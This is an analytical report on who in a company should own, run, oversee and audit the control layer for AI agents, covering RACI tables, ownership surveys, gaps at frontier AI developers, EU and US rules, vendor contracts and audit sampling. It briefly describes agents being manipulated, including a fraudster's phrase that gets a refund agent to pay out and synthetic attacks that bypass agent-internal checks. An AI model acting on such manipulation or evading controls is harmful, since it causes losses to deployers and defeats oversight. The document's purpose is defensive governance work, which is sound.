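Companies get into trouble when they fill one of the five jobs and assume that they have filled the rest. The engineers who install the software often become its owners by default. The number they enter on a settings page then determines how much fraud the company tolerates, although nobody has authorised them to make that decision.

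### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies already divide such duties under the three lines model. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* applies it to agents. Business departments are the first line. They own their agents, decide what authority the agents have and answer for what happens to customers. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, set risk policy, challenge the measurements and oversee containment. Internal audit, the third line, independently examines whether the controls are well designed and effective. The board and senior management remain accountable for how much risk the company takes.

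Suppose the accounts payable department held all five jobs. Its managers are judged on paying bills promptly, and a rule that holds payments to new accounts makes some bills late. Without being dishonest, they could loosen the rule, accept the extra fraud risk on the company's behalf and report that the layer works better because it holds fewer payments. Giving all five jobs to the risk department would cause the opposite problem. That department loses nothing when invoices go unpaid, so it would have little reason to remove a rule.

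Authority to stop the AI system is the only responsibility that several people can safely hold at once. A duty manager and a security responder can both have it, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a missed one. Each risk needs a single named person to accept it, because otherwise two people may each assume that the other has done so.

An organisation chart does not enforce these assignments, because whoever administers the software can often change its rules. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, therefore propose governing changes to the controls as strictly as the transactions. Their design specifies who holds the keys that sign permissions, who may upgrade the software and who may revoke every permission at once. A large change can require more approvers and a waiting period. They note that these safeguards prove that the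 holders of the right keys approved a change, but not that the change was prudent.

In the same design, each financial action that an agent proposes carries the agent's registered identity and, in a separate field, the name of the person who answers for its mandate. Gong and colleagues tested a prototype on 36 synthetic attacks, including missing approvals and outdated policies. An agent with direct access to the payment system carried out all 36. Checks inside the agent's own orchestration software let through 20, and an independent control let through none. All three arrangements accepted the eight legitimate actions. The test used fixed cases and no live model, and it could not show whether the named owners were fit for the job. Software that requires approval from an eligible person still cannot establish that the person understood the decision.

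### Comparing the candidates

Six parts of a company have a plausible claim to the layer. The table describes tendencies, and a particular company may differ.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Incentive | Authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Attacks, credentials and incidents | Prevent breaches, even if work stops | Can usually cut off access | Good, unless it also runs the layer |
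| IT or platform engineering | How the agents and their hooks work | Keep systems running and deliver new ones | Can change almost any setting | Weak, because it would judge its own systems |
| Risk | Losses and limits across departments | Avoid losses; little to gain from a useful agent | Can challenge, but may need a committee to block | Good |
| Legal and compliance | Law, regulators and evidence | Avoid violations | Can veto some uses, but seldom operates a stop | Good |
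| Chief AI officer | Models and the full range of agents | Often both to promote AI and to restrain it | Varies greatly | Weak if the company rewards adoption |
| Business unit | The work, the customers and the cost of mistakes | Income and speed | Sets the agents' tasks and budget | None |

The people who know most about a risk tend to be less independent. Loan officers know best what a bad loan looks like, but they work for the department that profits from lending. The five jobs therefore belong in different parts of the organisation. The business unit can accept risk up to a limit that someone else has set, engineers can run the software without writing the rules, and security can share the power to stop the system.

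Deloitte argues that security chiefs could help companies move from broad principles to named owners and measurable controls, even for risks outside security. It makes sense for them to coordinate this work, because security teams already run incident rotas and manage credentials. The case for letting them accept those risks is weaker, because a security chief has no special competence to decide whether a gap in loan approvals is tolerable.

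### Who holds the job in practice

Surveys give very different answers, partly because they ask about different kinds of ownership. The *AI Governance Profession Report*, produced by the privacy professionals' association IAPP with Credo AI, asked which function had primary responsibility for AI governance. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) surveyed more than 3,400 professionals in fields such as audit, security and privacy, and asked who was ultimately responsible. In *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026), Schellman, which sells compliance services, asked about decisions to buy and adopt AI. *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth*, from the research firm Verdantix, asked who had the final word on major AI investments.

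| Survey | Kind of ownership | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| IAPP | Primary responsibility for governance | Privacy 22%, legal and compliance 22%, IT 17%, data governance 10%, ethics 6% |
| ISACA | Ultimate responsibility | Board or executives 28%, chief information or technology officer 18%, security chief 13%, don't know 20% |
| Schellman | Buying and adoption | Chief information officer or head of IT 42%, chief data or AI officer 16%, chief executive 10% |
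| Verdantix | Final decision on investment | Chief AI officer 4%, although about 48% have one |

A company could give a different answer to each question without contradicting itself. Its head of IT might choose the agents, its privacy team write the policy and its board answer for the result. It is worrying that 20% did not know who was ultimately responsible. These figures do not show who can stop an agent, but 56% of ISACA's respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour. ISACA attributes the problem to a lack of owners and decision rights, and to untested procedures.

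Privacy teams seem to have taken on much of the work. IAPP's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* reports that 68% of privacy professionals have AI governance duties. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* cites IAPP research in which 67% said the privacy function had primary responsibility, three times the share in an earlier report. Companies are unlikely to have reorganised that quickly, so the increase probably reflects differences in the questions or respondents. Privacy staff know about personal data and legal evidence, but a fraudulent payment or a database failure may involve neither.

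The infographic for the IAPP (2025) report lists audit and internal control among the functions gaining AI governance duties, at 25% of organisations. This should concern auditors, because they will later have to judge their own work if those duties include operating the controls.

Directors and executives also disagree about how much ownership matters. Fortune (2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm Pearl Meyer in which 45% of board members, but only 22% of senior executives, ranked clear ownership and decision rights among the top three factors in being ready for AI. Executives more often chose data quality, infrastructure and security (49%, against 18% of board members). Peter Thies of Pearl Meyer explains that executives worry less about who owns AI because many of them are involved with it. One person can still be accountable for AI when many executives share the work.

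### ARIA's responsibility table

The Santander researchers make that distinction with a common management scheme called RACI, which names who is responsible for doing a task, who is accountable for the result, whom they must consult and whom they must inform. ARIA has six capabilities. Each has its own owners and leaves its own records, and internal audit reviews all of them:

| Capability | Does the work | Answers for it | Consulted | Main records |
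|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy specification | Responsible-AI team, compliance, legal, business risk | Board and senior management | Not specified | Rules, exceptions and amendments |
| Population assurance | Monitoring staff in the operating departments | Chief risk officer or risk committee | Model risk, independent risk | Drift measurements, thresholds, dependency graph |
| Bounded authority | Business | Business | Risk, compliance, legal | Each agent's authority and its changes |
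| Runtime enforcement | Platform or control team | Business and risk control | Compliance, security | Decisions, containments, reversals |
| Policy learning | Owner of the policy or control | Risk committee | Model risk, business, legal, compliance | Attack tests, replays, rollbacks |
| Oversight competence | Senior managers, staff training | The same people | Risk, compliance | Skill tests and recertifications |

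The board cannot read every rule in the policy specification, so in practice it would approve the limits and the procedure for changing them. In population assurance, the person who answers for the measurements is separate from the people who collect them. That person still depends on data from the departments being observed, so they should compare it with the records of the loan or payment system.

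The table's row on bounded authority is weak because the business both does the work and is accountable for it, while risk staff give advice that the business can apparently decline. ARIA's rules for promoting an agent require documented approval, but the table does not assign that approval to anyone outside the business.

Runtime enforcement has two accountable parties, so each may wait for the other to act during an incident. Gaube and colleagues found the same problem in hiring, where having two official overseers left nobody clearly responsible. A company should make just one party accountable. Responsibilities for policy learning are divided more clearly. Whoever owns a rule revises it after an incident, and the risk committee accepts or rejects the revision. Internal audit is explicitly excluded from that work. Senior managers and staff trainers share responsibility for oversight competence.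 The trainers can organise the exercises but cannot free reviewers from other work to attend them, so one senior manager should be accountable for whether the exercises take place.

The table substitutes for a proof that someone is responsible for every outcome, which is impractical to obtain. The researchers cite a mathematical result on whether a series of collective decisions can produce an outcome for which no individual agent is responsible. Answering that question is believed to be harder than solving NP-complete problems, so an exact check is unlikely to be feasible for a large system. Naming a person for each capability does not remove every gap, but it gives an investigator somewhere to start.

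### Raising a lending agent's limit

Suppose a lending agent may approve loans of up to 10,000 euros without asking anyone, and the bank wants to raise the limit to 25,000. The five jobs and ARIA's table suggest this sequence:

1. The head of consumer lending proposes the change, with the agent's record, the results of adversarial tests and a plan for reversing it.
2. Validators from outside the lending department test the agent on larger loans, since a good record with 8,000-euro loans is weak evidence about 20,000-euro ones. Risk staff estimate the effect on approval rates across all the bank's lending agents.
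3. The credit committee approves or refuses, and the chief risk officer has a veto. An approval expires after six months.
4. The platform team enters the new limit, and a second person compares it with the approval before it takes effect.
5. Lending staff monitor the loans while risk staff watch the combined results. Either group can restore the old limit at once without waiting for the committee.
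6. Internal audit later picks the change from the records and reconstructs who approved it and on what evidence.

The third step departs from ARIA's table, which would let the business approve its own request. Gong and colleagues also place a credit committee at this point in lending. The reason is that the business can benefit from a change that loses the bank money. Suppose the higher limit produces 400 extra loans averaging 18,000 euros, or 7.2 million euros in total. The loans earn 430,000 euros, mostly in the first year, and defaults cost 580,000 euros, mostly later. The bank loses 150,000 euros, but a department judged on this year's income would still want the change.

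The bank also has to check that its own staff are ready before the limit rises. If the reviewers have never assessed loans above 10,000 euros, they need practice on such cases before they can take over from the agent. Somebody must also be responsible for any mismatch between what the agent did and what the accounts show. In the design by Gong and colleagues, each mismatch has a record of how long it has been open, a point at which it goes to a superior, and a named person who may write it off.

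### Missing owners at AI developers

The companies that build the most capable models do not always show who holds these jobs. Carlucci and colleagues examined this with Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method that treats published plans as an early design and looks for missing parts. They applied it to their generic AI company, which is based on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports and enacted law. For each of 21 control relationships, they recorded who acts, what they do, what it affects and what information comes back.

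Monitoring and enforcement were fairly well specified, but four control actions had no named executor:

- Maintaining the policy on which sensitive internal resources a model may use.
- Assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, and writing the quarterly summaries that California law requires.
- Pausing, restricting or rerouting a model's use when confidence in it falls.
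- Reporting safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

Other controls had a named mechanism, but no one was named to write its rules. These were access controls, the list of commands an agent may run, automated tests of security properties, and sandboxes. Code reviewers cannot fill that gap because they examine one change at a time, not the whole policy. Some alarms also lacked an owner. For example, no one was named to receive the findings of a monitor that searches old activity records.

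The frameworks also name an executive safety officer who can allow temporary internal use of a model before its full audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues found no named role with the matching power to narrow deployment, although their detailed table includes restricting the scope of deployment among the same officer's scaling decisions. The clearer gap is that no named role has the power to pause or restrict a model already in use.

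The study cautions that the companies may have internal owners they have not disclosed. Its findings are therefore evidence of what outsiders can verify, not proof that the owners are missing. A company can repeat the exercise with its own internal documents, where a lack of public disclosure would not explain an empty cell.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, as part of streamlining before a stock market listing. But an OpenAI spokesperson said the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported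 to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget corrected its earlier story and apologised. It understands that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The Next Web kept its original article, placed OpenAI's denial above it, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Nobody disputes that senior staff at OpenAI are now responsible for separate subjects. The Financial Times reports that OpenAI replaced a unit that examined all catastrophic risks with several owners inside other teams. If so, no single team, in Constantin's words, "holds the whole picture". OpenAI says the team continues, with specialist leaders and one person above them. The practical difference is whether somebody has the time and duty to combine the specialists' findings. This matters for cases like the Hugging Face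 incident, which did not fit within one specialism. It is unclear from the public accounts who combines the findings or who can hold back a model because of them.

Who the specialists report to can also affect their independence. The Next Web reported in July that OpenAI had placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose enlarged role covers both research and safety. Safety staff therefore report to someone with authority over research, which could make their advice more effective, but the same executive has to weigh their objections against research progress.

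Ownership can be unclear even to insiders. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety work was so divided that they could not tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. Checkers also need protection from the people they check. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that dismissed researchers said their treatment would make others afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI defended the dismissals. Whatever the merits of that case, a company can reduce the fear by requiring board consent to dismiss the head of an independent checking function.

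### Central, federated or mixed ownership

Under central ownership, one team writes the rules and runs the layer for everyone. This works best when agents share models, data or tools, when they do similar work under the same laws, and when few staff have the necessary skills. However, the central team has limited capacity and local knowledge. If 40 departments each request three rule changes a month, and each change takes a day to examine, the team needs about six people for that work alone. Departments that wait too long will build agents the layer doesn't cover.

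Federated ownership lets each department or subsidiary write and enforce its own rules under common principles. It suits a group whose businesses differ greatly, operate under different laws and share few systems. It fails when harm crosses from one unit to another, as it could between the onboarding agent and the invoice agent, because neither agent's owner is responsible for the path between them.

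Most large companies that run connected agents need to divide ownership between a central team and individual departments. The central team keeps the registry, the decision point, the monitors that work across agents and a minimum set of rules that no department can loosen. Departments add rules for their own work and accept risk within limits that the board has approved. ARIA's policy design fits this arrangement because it sets common objectives, such as non-discrimination, translates them into the requirements of each jurisdiction, and sends conflicts to accountable people. The stricter rule should apply until those people decide.

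Committees alone will not supply the missing authority. BSI (2026), the British standards body, reports that 83% of organisations have an AI steering committee or intend to set one up, but only 53% have a formal approval process and 30% a process for assessing AI risk. It finds that no model of accountability has proved best, and that an owner's power, resources and reach across departments matter more than a title such as chief AI officer. Verdantix says organisations are centralising AI budgets faster than the authority to make decisions, which can leave a central team paying for agents it cannot restrict.

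A company of 20 people cannot fill five separate jobs. One manager may have to write the rules and accept the risk, while an engineer runs the software and either can stop it. The company can still ensure that no one changes a rule alone and that someone who did neither job, perhaps an outside accountant, tests a few decisions each year.

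## Dividing duties between companies and meeting the law

A company that has filled all five jobs still controls only part of each agent, because most agents run on other companies' models, platforms and tools. A fault can begin at one company and cause losses at a second, while only a third can correct it. Contracts and laws determine how far the company using the agent can make up for this lack of control.

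### One customer-service agent, four companies

An online retailer uses an agent that answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to 100 euros. The retailer is the deployer. It rents the agent from a platform company, which runs it on another company's model, and the refunds go through a payment service. Contracts differ, but the division might look like this:

| Company | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
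|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text sent to the model, and its replies | The model and its built-in filters | Requests to the model |
| Agent platform | The agent's steps, tool calls and memory | The software that runs the agent, and its hooks | The agent's runs |
| Payment service | Refund requests, but not the conversations behind them | Its own limits and fraud checks | Refunds |
| Retailer | Orders, refunds, complaints and whatever records the platform shares | Instructions, permissions and refund rules | The agent's access to orders and refunds |

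Each company can stop something, but for some faults no single company can see the problem, correct its cause and stop the harm. For example, the model provider might release a new version that more readily grants refunds when customers falsely claim a parcel never arrived. The retailer sees refunds rise, but it cannot inspect the model or restore the old version. The model provider could do both, but it receives only conversations in which each refund looks reasonable, and it never learns that the parcels arrived. The payment service sees only refunds within the limit.

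The retailer can at least stop the losses without waiting for the others, by withdrawing the agent's access to the payment service. If the agent grants 40 unjustified refunds an hour at 60 euros each, the retailer loses 2,400 euros an hour. Waiting six hours for the model provider's support desk would cost it 14,400 euros. Withdrawing access might take five minutes, during which it would lose 200 euros.

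Other faults are too spread out for any one deployer to notice. A fraudster who finds a sentence that reliably gets the AI system to issue refunds could use it twice at each of 500 retailers on the same platform. Each retailer would have two odd refunds among thousands. The platform could find all 1,000, but only if its contracts let it compare conversations from different retailers.

The retailer can narrow these gaps by negotiating five terms:

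- **Model changes:** The platform gives notice of a new model version and keeps the old one available for a fixed period.
- **Records:** The platform sends a copy of every tool call to storage that the retailer controls, as the call happens.
- **Hooks:** The contract lists the points at which the retailer's own software can hold an action.
- **Emergencies:** Each supplier names a contact who must respond within a set time, at any hour.
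- **Credentials:** The retailer issues the agent's access to the payment service and can withdraw it alone.

A small retailer may lack the bargaining power to get the first four. It should insist on the fifth, because it is the only one that works when a supplier does not answer.

### A layer from the agent's vendor or a separate one

The platform company may well offer the retailer its own control layer. Forrester favors keeping the layer outside the agent's platform, and cites Airbnb, where guardrails outside the service under test automatically halt an experiment if its measurements drift too far.

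This is a market researcher's view, and it rests on analogies. Forrester does not compare failures at companies with built-in layers to failures at companies with separate ones. Its evidence of demand comes from sellers. In Forrester's February 2026 poll of 47 technology vendors, 79% considered the agent control plane a distinct product category and 40% reported that customers were actively asking for one. Forrester also acknowledged in December 2025 that existing control planes were mostly embedded in individual vendors' products, so a buyer who wants a separate layer should check how much of it works outside its maker's platform.

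The main argument for built-in control is access. The platform company can interrupt a task midway, update the checks on the day it changes the agent, and inspect the agent's plans, which few platforms expose to outside software. The retailer also has only one contract and one supplier to call when something fails. A separate layer adds another company that holds powerful credentials and whose mistakes can stop the agent.

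However, a built-in layer is likely to share more causes of failure with the agent, and it leaves the platform company to report its own failures. It also covers only that company's agents, and the retailer may lose the records if it changes supplier.

A retailer with one platform can reasonably start with that platform's built-in control layer, as long as it keeps the payment credentials and a copy of the records itself. A company with agents on several platforms needs its own registry and decision point, with each vendor's built-in checks as an additional safeguard. Buying the control layer from a different vendor does not guarantee independence, since the product may run on the same cloud and use the same model to judge the agent's actions.

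Connecting a separate layer also takes custom work, because the technical standards are incomplete. Forrester identified three gaps in March 2026:

| Gap | What exists | What is missing | Effect on the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | OpenTelemetry, an open project, has experimental formats for recording model calls and tool use | The agent's identity for governance purposes and the policy that applied | The layer learns that the refund tool ran, but not under which rule |
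| Identity | Separate protocols connect agents to tools and to one another | A portable description of an agent's model, tools, permissions and spending limits | Staff enter the refund limit again in every system |
| Commands and alarms | Custom connections for each product | A common format for orders such as "withdraw this tool" and for reports of drift | A stop order that works on one platform may do nothing on another |

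Forrester considers identity the most serious gap because the other two depend on it. The firm advises companies to adopt the experimental record formats now, since adding records to finished systems would cost more.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same problem. Forrester reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Another NIST centre published a concept paper on how existing identity systems could apply to agents, and took comments until 2 April. The initiative may eventually make separate control layers easier to connect, but it does not require any company to have one.

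### The EU AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

No law or official guidance discussed here requires a company to run a single control layer across all its AI systems. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the parts of one, but its duties apply to individual systems. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

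Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and they are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems tied to regulated products, such as medical devices.

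The retailer's agent is probably not high-risk, since the Act's list does not include answering questions or paying small refunds. Its provider must still make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, a duty that has applied since August 2026. The retailer must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus makes clear that it need not guarantee any particular level.

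A bank's lending agent is a better example of what will change in December 2027:

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Builds the system to record events automatically, and keeps the logs it controls | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assigns competent people to oversee it |
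| Monitoring | Collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's life | Monitors its use and reports risks and serious incidents |

The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises deployers' duties, which include following the provider's instructions, telling workers and their representatives about a system used in the workplace, and informing people when the system helps make decisions about them.

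The Act's logging duty is weaker when several companies are involved. In the wording that activemind.legal reprints, deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and the Act limits the provider's duty in the same way. If the logs are on a platform that belongs to neither of them, each may argue that someone else controls them. The Act also does not require everything an evidence record would contain, such as the full delegation chain. A bank that wants to reconstruct its agents' decisions should therefore secure its own copy of the records by contract.

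Post-market monitoring is the provider's duty to track a system after its release. The Omnibus keeps this duty but drops the plan for a compulsory template, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains. The Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk duties apply. The Omnibus did not postpone the article on monitoring, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

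As part of this duty, the provider must, where relevant, analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems, which is the Act's nearest equivalent to a population-level monitor. However, a provider usually cannot see the other agents that a bank uses. The bank can see them but has no matching duty to analyse them together. Under EU law, a bank that complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law also automatically meets the deployer's duty to monitor a high-risk system.

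The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The Omnibus does not settle whether replacing an agent's underlying model counts as a significant design change, so it would be risky for a bank to plan on the exemption for an agent whose model changes every few months.

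### When the deployer becomes the provider

The retailer could take on a provider's duties for software that another company wrote. If it began using its customer-service agent to decide who may pay in instalments, the agent would be assessing creditworthiness, and this change of purpose would make the retailer the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027, the retailer would have to supply the system's logging, oversight and technical documentation.

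The Omnibus specifies the help the original provider must then give: technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the platform's terms could therefore leave the retailer with all of a provider's duties and no right to the documents it needs to meet them. The retailer should read those terms before it gives the agent a new task.

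For systems that are high-risk from the start, the Act requires a written agreement between the provider and the companies that supply its models, tools and services. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Free, open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The Omnibus allows fines for breaching this duty or the duty to help a new provider. The deployer is not a party to the agreement, so a bank that buys a lending agent depends on how well its supplier negotiated.

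Supervision follows the same divisions. If one company makes both the model and the agent, the EU's AI Office alone supervises that company, while a national authority supervises an unrelated deployer. If a different company built the agent on a rented model, a national authority supervises that company too. The AI Office does not have exclusive authority over AI systems that financial institutions provide under the supervision of financial regulators. Where the AI Office is in charge, it can order access to a system, require a company to preserve its records, and inspect its premises. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. That is far too slow for an incident in progress, so the retailer still needs its own power to stop refunds.

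National authorities have had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, but according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), a member state can begin enforcement in practice only after it has set up its authority.

The Omnibus already helps companies that monitor outcomes across many agents. It lets providers and deployers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data would not work. They must protect the data, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and not give other parties access to it. The last condition appears to rule out sending such data to an outside vendor's control layer, which is another reason to calculate approval gaps inside the lender's own systems.

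### What US bank supervisors expect

American bank supervisors rely more on guidance than on detailed AI law. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of models, a term that here includes any complex statistical or economic method for producing estimates. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. Under the same footnote, a bank's general risk management should still determine suitable controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover.

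The exclusion can apply to only part of a loan decision. If an agent collects an applicant's documents and then calls a traditional credit-scoring model, SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the agent. The guidance may also cover only part of the control layer. A fixed rule that blocks loans above 10,000 euros is not a model under the guidance, because it involves no statistical theory. A drift monitor that turns thousands of decisions into a statistical score might be one, and the bank would then have reason to validate it.

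SR 26-2 is still useful for designing a layer. Its sound practices include assessing the risk of models together as well as separately, with attention to their dependence on the same data and assumptions. A bank should also validate what it buys and monitor the results, even though vendors may withhold code, data or methods. The guidance is not compulsory, and supervisors cannot criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or unsafe practices.

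The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and said that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The framework uses "super intelligence" as the new official name for AI in general, and it applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

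The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. As the OCC (2026) notes, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what examiners may consider. A bank may record each system's purpose, data, permitted actions and grounds for suspension. For its more consequential systems, it may also test how it would detect a failure, contain it and continue essential work. The framework also covers outside agents, such as a customer's, that contact the bank through its own channels.

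These items closely match the parts of a control layer, and a bank that has one could answer many of an examiner's questions from its registry and records. But the framework sets no enforceable requirements. Under it, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to add up AI risk across the organisation. A bank could therefore satisfy the framework with separate controls in its payments, lending and security departments, if those controls worked.

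Examiners can still press a bank on practices that no rule requires. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI governance, vendors and kill switches during routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

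In a report on cybersecurity, the OCC (2026), a US bank supervisor, notes that it has legal authority to examine certain services that other companies provide to banks. An examination could reveal a weakness that a contract allows the vendor to withhold from its customers, but examinations happen only occasionally, so the bank still has to monitor the vendor's agent every day.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

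Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks before deploying it, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life and help end users act responsibly. Each organisation can decide whether to do this with one layer or several separate controls.

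Singapore also has the older FEAT principles for finance (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency). Forrester cites them in support of independent oversight, audit trails and accountable human decisions, all of which a bank can provide without buying a separate control plane.

### Control from outside the company

None of these arrangements gives a deployer any say in how its supplier trains the next model. Some proposals would give outsiders part of that control. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek coordination with China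 while keeping its export controls.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made the plan more specific. It outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. Under this proposal, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

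An evaluator inside a laboratory could see how the company trains its models and uses them internally, which outsiders currently have to infer from published documents. That access alone would not let the evaluator block training, so the power to do so would have to come from the law. The evaluators' independence also depends on who chooses them, pays them and can dismiss them. If the laboratory does all three, they are not independent of the company they evaluate.

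According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies obtaining rules that serve themselves instead of the public. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large developer can afford audits and risk assessments that might ruin a small one, and a general slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) made a related point about the September essay, noting that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf favours regulation and objects to letting the industry regulate itself, so the same conflict of interest can be an argument for stronger public control.

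Amodei's interest in the outcome does not show that the proposals are bad. The charge of regulatory capture is strongest against duties with high fixed costs, unless they apply only to the largest developers. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would first restrict the company with the strongest model and could give its rivals time to catch up.

Even under strict outside control of AI laboratories, the retailer would still need its own checks, because an evaluator at the model provider would never see the retailer's refunds. But the evaluator might discover before release that a new model is easier to persuade. If the law required the provider to pass such findings on, the retailer could lower its refund limit before the update arrived.

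## Auditing the control layer

A company that has a contractual right to copies of its records and can stop an agent itself may still struggle to convince others that its controls work. Directors, regulators and customers learn little from a demonstration, because the people who built the control layer choose what to show. An auditor needs evidence the builders did not select and, where possible, do not control.

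### An audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor examines how the control layer for a company's payment agents worked over the past six months. The auditor first rewrites untestable claims, such as "We have robust oversight", as claims that a test could disprove: every agent's payment passes the decision point before money moves, every decision leaves a complete record, and the duty manager can stop all payment agents within 30 minutes.

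The scope also determines what the audit can miss. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe audits that reach a correct conclusion about one part of a company and a wrong one about the whole. They write about developers of the most capable models, but their four types of error apply equally well to a control layer:

| Error | How it could happen here |
|---|---|
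| Portfolio blindness | The auditor tests the well-run invoice agent and misses an internal agent with broader permissions |
| Configuration drift | The auditor tests a copy with stricter thresholds than the live system, or someone loosens them a week later |
| Safe parts, unsafe whole | Each agent passes alone, but one can change the bank details that another uses |
| Boundary mismatch | The payment gateway is well defended, but any engineer can edit its rules |

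Next, the auditor needs the population, a list of all the actions the layer should have checked. This list should come from the bank, because the layer's records cannot show what bypassed it. If the bank lists 50,000 agent payments and the layer has records of 49,200, at least 800 are missing from the layer's records, and a sample drawn from those records would never include them. Gong and colleagues likewise say that independent staff must test whether the population is complete. Agents that use employees' credentials complicate the count, so the auditor should start with all payments and then identify which ones agents made.

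Suppose instead that the totals agree. The auditor picks 300 payments at random from the bank's list, looks for a complete record of each, and finds all 300. If 1% of payments lacked a complete record, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The exact limit at 95% confidence comes from solving

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 0.0099. The auditor can therefore report with 95% confidence that the share without a complete record is below about 1%. That still allows for almost 500 of the 50,000 payments. If one of the 300 records had been incomplete, the limit would have risen to about 1.6%.

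A random sample also includes too few rare actions. If 400 of the payments went to accounts that had changed within the previous week, the sample would contain only two or three of them. These are the payments most likely to be fraudulent, so the auditor should check all 400.

A complete record can still describe a wrong decision, so the auditor replays the sampled decisions by running the recorded inputs through a separate copy of the decision software, loaded with the rules in force at the time. A payment of 6,000 euros approved in March may have been correct under a limit of 10,000, even if the limit is now 5,000, so the company has to keep every version of its rules and record when each took effect. A mismatch between the replayed and recorded decisions points to an altered record, an unrecorded rule change or faulty software. The auditor also has to compare the rules with the company's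 written policy, because a match shows only that the software applied the rules. If no rule covered new bank details, for example, the replay would approve the fraudulent invoice payment again.

Replay does not work for decisions made by people, and it works poorly for those made by language models. For both, a second reviewer can decide a sample of cases without seeing the original decisions, and the auditor can report how often the two sets of decisions differ.

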